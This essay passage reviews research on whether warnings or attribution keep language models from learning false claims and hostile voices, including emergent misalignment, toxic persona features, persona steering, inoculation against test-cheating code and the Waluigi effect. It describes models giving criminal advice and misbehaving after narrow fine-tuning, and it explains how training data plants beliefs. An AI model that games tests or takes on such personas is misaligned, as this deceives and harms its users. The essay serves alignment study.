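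The experiment closest to Mr Hale's manner of speaking involved bad behaviour instead of false facts. Mayne and colleagues wrote conversations in which an assistant behaves badly, and put a warning above each one that a model should not respond like this. They then trained models on these texts as plain documents. Not every model they tested learned the bad behaviour as readily with the warnings as without them, but Qwen3-30B-A3B picked it up at similar rates either way, most clearly on questions similar to the training examples.

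Others see a weaker effect in the same results. The forum post *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* reports that the rate of misbehaviour in this experiment was between the rates after training on unflagged bad conversations and after training on good ones. In a later comment, Ivanov put the warning's effect at roughly 20% to 80%. On either reading, warnings seem to work better against a behaviour than against a false fact, but they don't reliably stop the assistant from adopting the behaviour.

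### Why the warning has so little effect

A model can learn to predict these documents without believing their claims. Mayne and colleagues showed this with the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They fine-tuned the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents with repeated warnings and, at the same time, on 150 questions about the claim. The original model wrote the answers, so they either denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The resulting model still denied the claim in conversation. Its loss on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as for a model that was trained without the extra questions and believed the claim.

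So two models can predict the documents equally well and give opposite answers about Vesuvius, just as two models with the same loss could differ over Mr Hale's accusation once the warning is gone. But when the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents alone, the belief rate quickly rose. They conclude that training has an inductive bias towards treating the claims as true, meaning it tends to settle on that solution even though others fit the data. They don't explain where the bias comes from.

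Models may learn the statement and not the warning because of how the documents are written. A story about Sheeran's race contains dozens of details that make sense if he won, such as his time, the crowd's reaction and the interviews afterwards. A model that represents the victory as a fact can predict all of these a little better. The warnings are repetitive, so the model can learn to predict them almost as stock phrases, without connecting them to anything else it has learned about Sheeran. This is a guess, but it would also explain why models do learn from a denial inside the sentence, since a model can't predict "did not win" well without learning that he didn't.

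In an unpublished test, the same researchers put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, masked the loss on that paragraph, and trained the model to answer with one of the usual documents. The model trained on every word of the document, but its belief in the claim didn't increase. A likely reason is that predictable words change the model less during training. If the user's message says that Sheeran won, the model can predict the document's sentences about his victory by copying from the message, without changing what it says elsewhere.

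Slocum and colleagues had obtained a similar result by fine-tuning a model on conversations that began with an instruction listing false facts and asking the model to act as if they were true. After training, the model did not believe the facts when the instruction was absent. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training affected a role-playing persona and left the model's usual truthful character unchanged. But the model could also have copied the facts from the instruction instead of learning them, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Copying can't fully explain the result, however, because a similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced belief without entirely preventing it.

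Both explanations suggest that a frame protects the default voice when it makes the bad words more predictable. This would help explain why inoculation prompting works. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, use this technique to limit what a model learns from bad examples. During training, they explicitly instruct the model to do the unwanted thing, such as write code that cheats on its tests. When they later use the model without that instruction, it misbehaves less than it would have after ordinary training on the same examples. O'Brien and colleagues found that a prompt of this kind was more effective at keeping dangerous advice from spreading than their documents about a special quarantine mode.

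Asking for bad behaviour protects a model fairly well, while condemning it hardly helps at all. The forum post on the analogy calls this difference puzzling and describes both results as cases of the same problem, a model failing to learn that a behaviour belongs only in a certain context. Part of the explanation may be that the two experiments measure different things. Tests of inoculation prompting often measure whether bad behaviour spreads to new situations, while the questions about Sheeran concern the same claim that appears in the documents. A frame might stop a lesson from spreading without stopping the model from learning it.

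### Whether the same happens in pretraining

Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned already trained models on many documents about one claim at a time. In pretraining, documents about Sheeran would be mixed with text on millions of other subjects, including accounts of races he didn't win. A model that predicted his name whenever someone mentioned the 100 metres would do worse on those accounts, so training would push it harder to confine the false story to its context. The researchers also trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Varying the size of that set made little difference, but full training might.

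Everyday experience with language models also suggests that they can learn from frames. They have trained on a lot of writing about Harry Potter, much of it without a warning that he isn't real, and they still describe him as fictional. This is weak evidence, because many other pages describe him as a character in a series of novels, and this kind of denial is more effective.

Mayne and colleagues looked for a natural example in retracted scientific papers, which often stay online with only a short notice at the top. In rough, unpublished trials, models sometimes repeated a retracted finding when asked about the topic, even though they identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. That looks like the same effect, but the models may also have trained on copies from before the retraction.

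Late fine-tuning can make a model worse at telling fact from fiction, even on subjects the new documents don't cover. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, fine-tuned chat-trained models on invented documents about AI systems with unusual habits. The probability Qwen3-14B assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. When the researchers instead trained the same kind of update on the base model and then added it to the chat-trained one, the figure was 25%. Some of what Mayne and colleagues observed may therefore be a side effect of fine-tuning a model that had already been chat-trained.

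But training the base model doesn't remove the problem. Nutter and colleagues used five of the false claims from *Negation Neglect* in the same comparison, and the models' belief scores were almost as high when the update came from the base model (82 out of 100, against 93). This shows that a base model can easily learn a false claim from concentrated documents. It doesn't show whether warnings would have more effect on a base model.

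Another difference is that pretraining gives a model many chances to learn what a frame means. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can learn to trust one source more than another. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about the people. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did.

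The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, and gave it no answers to check them against. It learned more from the definitions with the reliable tag, although nothing in the new text showed that they were better. The effect was small and appeared only in models with at least a billion parameters. In one test, the model learned more from definitions with a new tag than from those with the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar experiment in which models learned to repeat the claims of whichever of two invented news sources had proved more accurate.

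More recent work suggests that training on a variety of facts helps a great deal. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to accept any fact placed inside a special tag. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting a tag that stated the relevant fact before each document and masking the loss on the tag. They then put new facts in the tag and asked simple questions about them. The model answered as if the fact were true, without mentioning the tag, 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. It also remained better at telling real things from invented ones than models fine-tuned on a single fact.

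The model had learned a general rule for using the tag, which a model trained only on stories about Sheeran has little chance to do. Sutradhar and Roger even added documents about true facts to keep the tag from becoming a sign of falsehood, so they evidently thought a model could learn such a sign. But their tag is meant to make the model accept a statement, which is the opposite of a warning's purpose. Mayne and colleagues made a small attempt to teach a model what warnings mean by training it on many denied claims, with mixed or negative results.

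These experiments make it plausible that frames have more influence in pretraining than in the test with Sheeran. Minder and colleagues found benefits from inserting comments into harmful pages, which also suggests this, although they didn't measure belief in particular claims.

### What Ms Ortiz should say

Suppose Ms Ortiz answers Mr Hale with "That is false." His sentence stays in the text unchanged, and hers is a stock phrase that could follow almost any statement. A model can predict both without learning anything about crime in Northtown. This is similar to the documents with warnings, where models trained on them treated the claim as true.

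Her actual reply, that the crime figures are the same everywhere, is more like a correction, because it gives the model something true to learn that conflicts with the accusation. In the experiments, such corrections substantially reduced belief in the false claim, but much of it remained, especially when the claim was plausible. People who already think badly of Northtown would find Mr Hale's claim plausible, and a model trained on what they write might rate it as plausible too.

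"Northtowners steal no more than others" would train a model differently, because the denial is part of the statement about Northtowners. To predict "no more" after "Northtowners steal", a model has to learn something that contradicts Mr Hale. If the reporter printed only this sentence, the page would resemble the documents that described a claim as a myth. But it would still put the town's name next to a word for stealing, so a model could associate the two, as happened with Brennan Holloway and dentistry. A sentence about how often Northtowners return lost wallets would avoid that association.

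If the reporter also prints Mr Hale's accusation, the model trains on the accusation and the denial together. One of the researchers recalls a few unpublished runs in which half the documents supported a false claim and half denied it within the sentence. For the more absurd claims, the model's belief ended near zero. The model might therefore believe Ms Ortiz's denial even when Mr Hale's accusation is on the same page. But this evidence is only a recollection, and an insult to a town is easier to believe than a singer's Olympic medal.

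None of these experiments used a quotation. The documents stated the false story as fact, then added a warning in a second voice that it was false. In the Northtown report, "Mr Hale said" comes before the accusation in the same sentence. Attributions like this appear throughout pretraining data, so a model may learn that Mr Hale says such things without learning that they are true. If so, an attribution could work where a warning fails, but nobody seems to have tested this with quoted speech.

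Mr Hale's sentence also combines a factual claim with contempt for the town. The claim that the council stole the flood relief money in 1987 is like those about Sheeran and Vesuvius, in that a model could learn it from a page that labels it a lie, then repeat it politely as the assistant. The contempt is harder to pass on this way, because an assistant can accept a false claim and keep its usual tone. The questions about Sheeran measured only what the assistant asserts. A model that has learned Ms Ortiz's denial, and gives it whenever anyone asks about Northtown, may still write "thieves" after Mr Hale's opening quotation mark.

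## What chat training does to voices learned earlier

Most people talk to an assistant and never use a base model. Chat training usually adjusts only the assistant's replies. Mr Hale hardly ever appears in that training, so any change to his voice is a side effect. Perhaps only his weight falls, in which case a prompt that names him and opens a quotation mark can raise it again. But chat training changes the same parameters that the model uses to predict him, so it could also change what he says when he does speak, or leave the model unable to imitate him.

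### One character out of many

Marks and colleagues lean towards the milder possibility. According to their persona selection model, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real and fictional people and AI systems. Chat training then draws out one of these characters, which they call the Assistant, and refines its personality. The other characters remain in the model. This would explain why Tice and colleagues still found an effect after chat training when they added documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining.

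Some of the evidence comes from what chat-trained models write outside a conversation. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation markers, the model continued the text as if it were part of a code file, as a base model might, instead of writing a poem.

In another test, which fits this pattern less well, they wrote a message in which a user says a coin toss will decide whether an assistant gets a harmless probability problem (heads) or has to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty versions of the message, its base model gave the two results about equal probability.

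In this test, the model was predicting the user's words, not the Assistant's, so chat training had changed its predictions for a speaker it was not supposed to be playing. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into the other characters, but they also give other explanations. If the traits do leak, a chat-trained model might still play Mr Hale when asked, but its Mr Hale would be milder than the one in the newspapers.

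They say they don't know how complete their account is, and they mainly doubt whether an assistant's goals all belong to the Assistant character. The language model might have aims of its own and use the Assistant as a mask, or it might be a neutral simulator in which only the characters have goals. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which training produces a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. For example, a model trained to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics could learn to play a liar, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and whose denial is honest. A model could likewise avoid abuse by changing characters whenever the subject came up, even if none of them had learned to disapprove of it.

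Marks and colleagues also think it is too strong to say that chat training only changes how likely each character is. Chat-trained models have some internal features that their base models lack, such as those related to refusing, though in one study they cite, these made up less than 1% of the total. They note, as a limit of their own evidence, that researchers may find it easier to interpret the features a model keeps from pretraining than the ones it learns later.

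### Features and steering

Researchers can train a separate program, a sparse autoencoder, to express a model's hidden state at each token as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a very large set. To find out what a feature represents, they read the texts on which it is most active. One feature might respond to French and another to sarcasm.

To steer a model with a feature, researchers add its pattern $d$ to the hidden state $h$ at some layer of the network while the model writes:

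$$h' = h + \alpha d,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. Steering alters the network directly, so success doesn't show that somebody typing a prompt could get the same result.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used both tools to study why training a model on narrow bad examples can make it misbehave in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

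The team had trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They picked the thousand features whose activity had risen most after the bad fine-tuning and steered the original model with each. One, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misbehaving models made them behave better.

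In ordinary documents, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Of the next three strongest features, one responded to sarcasm in reported speech, another to sarcastic quotations from fictional characters, and the third to long passages of sarcastic advice. So three of the four features that did most to turn the assistant bad were most active on words that the writer attributed to someone else. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that the model learned such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened them because they make bad advice easier to predict.

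This is some of the best evidence that quoted voices leave usable traces. Stories and news reports usually portray people like these with disapproval, and the model evidently formed the feature anyway. But the researchers did not sort the documents by the writer's attitude, so the model could have learned the feature mainly from abusive forum posts that were not quoted inside another text, and then reused it for quotations. The feature also responds to a type of character, so it is closer to one part of Mr Hale than to a copy of him.

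About 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove almost all the measured misbehaviour that training on insecure code had caused in a model. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it has nothing to do with code. A model can't learn a new personality from so few examples, so they probably changed its prediction of which character the assistant was. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours remained slightly above their original levels after further training.

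### Following the features back to web pages

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of text that persona features come from. They fine-tuned four open chat-trained models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave coherent but misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of open-ended questions, as judged by another language model.

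The researchers picked 126 features that had become more active and whose descriptions suggested a link to bad behaviour. Steering with 25 of them made a well-behaved model misbehave. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, a single feature raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The best features in the other three models reached only 16% to 35%. The Gemma feature activates on requests that an assistant switch to an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. When steered with it, the model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, sometimes adding that they were only hypothetical.

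Vetter and colleagues then ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents for the Gemma feature were largely about dark characters, manipulation and domination. Across all the features, many of the top documents were opinion posts and blogs, and others came from fan sites about fictional characters.

A fan site's encyclopedia entry about a villain is mostly description, and its author need not speak in the villain's voice. If such an entry can help a model form a feature that later produces villainous speech, a model trained on a description of Mr Hale instead of his rant may still learn more of his voice than the lack of quotations suggests. This is only a possibility, because the study is correlational. The companies haven't published their pretraining data, so the million documents came from an open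 collection that probably resembles it. A document can also activate a feature without having helped to create it.

To test the connection, the researchers fine-tuned models on the documents, presented as the assistant's replies. This did not reliably produce misbehaviour. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that answered incoherently about a third of the time. Fine-tuning was more effective when another language model used each document to write a new question and answer. Training on these raised the rate to 10.4% for Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% when the starting documents were random. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning may give the assistant's role a character the model has already learned instead of teaching it a new one. If so, a model could be trained on a lot of villainous text without its assistant becoming a villain, but later training could still give the assistant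 that character.

### Traits that form early

Researchers can also find a trait without a sparse autoencoder. They have a model write some passages that show the trait and some that show its opposite, average the model's internal activity over each set, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction they can use for steering. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, did this at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion parameters. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex, who might for example intend to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do after finding a neighbour's wallet.

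The directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method can find them only once a model writes coherent sentences. The direction for "evil" was near full strength after about 12 billion tokens, whereas the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. The researchers attribute the difference to how common and simple evil is online. Steering a base model with the evil direction raised its average evil score from about 1 to 23 out of 100 on prompts written as dialogue, and from about 2 to 13 on prompts that described a character. These effects are clear, but most of the steered text was still far from evil.

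The early directions also steered the finished chat model, even though the directions changed a lot during pretraining. The earliest had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final versions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

In one stage of OLMo-3's chat training, the model imitated sample answers, which made it less responsive to the direction for rudeness. The directions for evil and flattery lost strength only in the next stage, preference training, in which the model learns which of two answers people prefer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that chat training weakens the traits but never erases them.

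"Never" is a little strong. When the researchers repeated the work on another open model, Apertus, directions for evil taken from before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version, although the other early directions mostly still worked. Evil is the trait closest to Mr Hale's contempt. Also, premise 4 is about what a model can produce when prompted, which is a stronger sense of "can produce" than what it does when researchers add a direction to the network. Chat training could leave the direction in place and still make it very hard for a user to activate.

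Some people go further and suspect that suppressing a character makes it easier to bring out. Nardo (2023) proposed this in a forum post, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Nardo argued that texts which state a rule often then describe someone breaking it, and that once a character has been described in detail, describing its opposite takes very little extra information. Nardo also conjectured that a chatbot will eventually turn into its opposite in a long conversation, because a rebel can pretend to be polite but a sincerely polite character would never be rude.

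Bayes' rule doesn't support this last step. Suppose a secret rebel starts with a weight of 5%. Each polite reply lowers that weight slightly, and a rude one raises it sharply. If the model draws its replies from its own mixture, and each conversation has one fixed character, these changes cancel out on average. The rebel should then take over in about 5% of conversations, however long they last. Nardo calls the idea a tentative conjecture and supports it with theoretical arguments and with examples of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot becoming rude and not recovering. The reply *thoughts on the waluigi effect* also expresses doubt that the effect applies to simple traits whose opposites are already common in the training data.

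### Why chat models play villains badly

If a chat model keeps the villains' voices it learned before chat training, it should be able to play a villain on request. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave chat models from several companies a character's profile and a scene, and told them to act as an expert actor would. Another language model then looked for lines that were out of character. The test used 800 fictional characters, 200 from each of four types, drawn from a larger collection in which some types were much more common than others.

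| Type of character | Share of the larger collection | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

Scores start at 5. Each inconsistency lowers the score by half a point times its severity, which runs from 1 to 5. The worst one carries a small extra penalty, and longer parts get a small bonus. The gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains is therefore equivalent to roughly one more minor inconsistency per character. The models played villains worse than paragons, but they were not especially good at paragons either.

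Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the models' trouble playing villains, because the models did worst with hypocritical, deceitful and selfish characters, whose traits conflict most directly with what developers want from an assistant. In one scene from a fantasy series, the scheming queen Maeve tries to get into the tower of a suspicious king, Erawan. Claude Opus 4.1 turned their contest into a shouting match with physical threats. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu, wrote a more convincing battle of wits and had the highest villain score of any model, 2.96.

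Refusal to play a villain probably doesn't explain that scene, since the model had Erawan threaten to send Maeve back "in pieces". Refusals may have lowered scores elsewhere, but Yi and colleagues don't report how often they occurred.

Suppression explains more of it. Apart from the shouting, the judge complained that Maeve gave away the location of a key and that Erawan revealed a family secret. One would expect these mistakes if an assistant's honesty and helpfulness had carried over to two characters who lie. The evil direction in OLMo-3 also weakened during preference training, which fits this explanation. But GLM-4.6's Erawan gave away a weakness too, and one scene is limited evidence.

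Models might also play villains badly because they lack the skill. The scarcity of villains doesn't seem to explain this, since egoists were more common than paragons in the collection and the models played them almost as badly as villains. This is only a rough check, because the collection isn't the models' training data. A better explanation is that manipulative characters are difficult to write. The writer has to keep track of what Maeve wants, what she pretends to want and what Erawan suspects, while a hero can usually say what he means. Paragons described as loyal lost more points on average (3.43) than villains described as cruel (3.33), which suggests that morality isn't the only source of difficulty.

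Chat training might also have destroyed the skill. Yi and colleagues didn't test any base models, so their results can't show whether the skill was destroyed, suppressed, or never learned. A fair comparison would have a base model and its chat version continue the same scenes as stories, without an instruction to act. If the base model wrote the better Maeve, chat training would be responsible. Researchers could then steer the chat version to see whether it still had the skill, though Maeve needs more subtlety than the comically evil character that GPT-4o produced when steered with the toxic persona feature.

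Suppression combined with the difficulty of the roles seems the most likely explanation. Mr Hale is also an easier part than Maeve, because he says what he thinks, and these models fell back on open aggression when they failed at subtlety. Begbie, the violent and impulsive bully in *Trainspotting*, was one of the villains they played best. A low average score for villains is therefore weak evidence that a chat model couldn't write "Northtowners are thieves" in Mr Hale's manner.

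### When the characters blur together

Later training can also damage a model's ability to keep characters apart. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that this damage is part of what happens when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave. They suggest that the assistant may become a darker character and that the model may also get worse at handling characters in general.

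Researchers fine-tuned one copy of each of four chat models on insecure computer code and another on secure code. Every version then answered a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people, such as a tour guide specializing in Himalayan plants. It answered each question ten times per role, on a scale from 0 to 5.

After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's characters gave one of the two most extreme answers 73% of the time, up from 19%. Their answers also became less consistent. Across the four models, a measure of stability between repetitions fell by 75% on average. In 109 of 3,000 combinations of role and question, GPT-4o's ten answers differed by at least four points on the six-point scale, which had never happened before the fine-tuning. Scores on a test of general knowledge didn't fall detectably, so the models had not simply become less capable.

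But training on secure code did much of the same damage. It raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48% and reduced stability by 60% on average. So most of the loss of stability seems to come from narrow fine-tuning of any kind, and the harmful content adds to it.

Costa and Vicente have another reason to doubt that the models simply switched to a toxic character. The original models gave low ratings to questions about care and fairness when they played toxic characters. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering without a role, rated these and nearly all other questions highly. In one of the Qwen models, the activity produced by a thousand different roles also varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code. The number of directions fell by 10.5% at the final layer, about seven percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers,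 however, the two declines differed by only half a percentage point.

This is a problem for the idea that later training changes only how much weight each voice gets, because these models became worse at playing people who had nothing to do with insecure code. It isn't good evidence that chat training has the same effect, because all four models had already been through chat training, and GPT-4o's answers in its roles had been quite stable until the extra fine-tuning.

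Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also worked with a GPT-4o trained on insecure code, and found that it recovered after about 120 examples. This is hard to reconcile with a severe collapse, because so few examples would be unlikely to rebuild a lost ability to tell characters apart. However, they tested only whether the assistant behaved well again. The tour guide and the other characters might have remained as crude and changeable as before. Giving the recovered model the same questionnaire in the same hundred roles would settle this.
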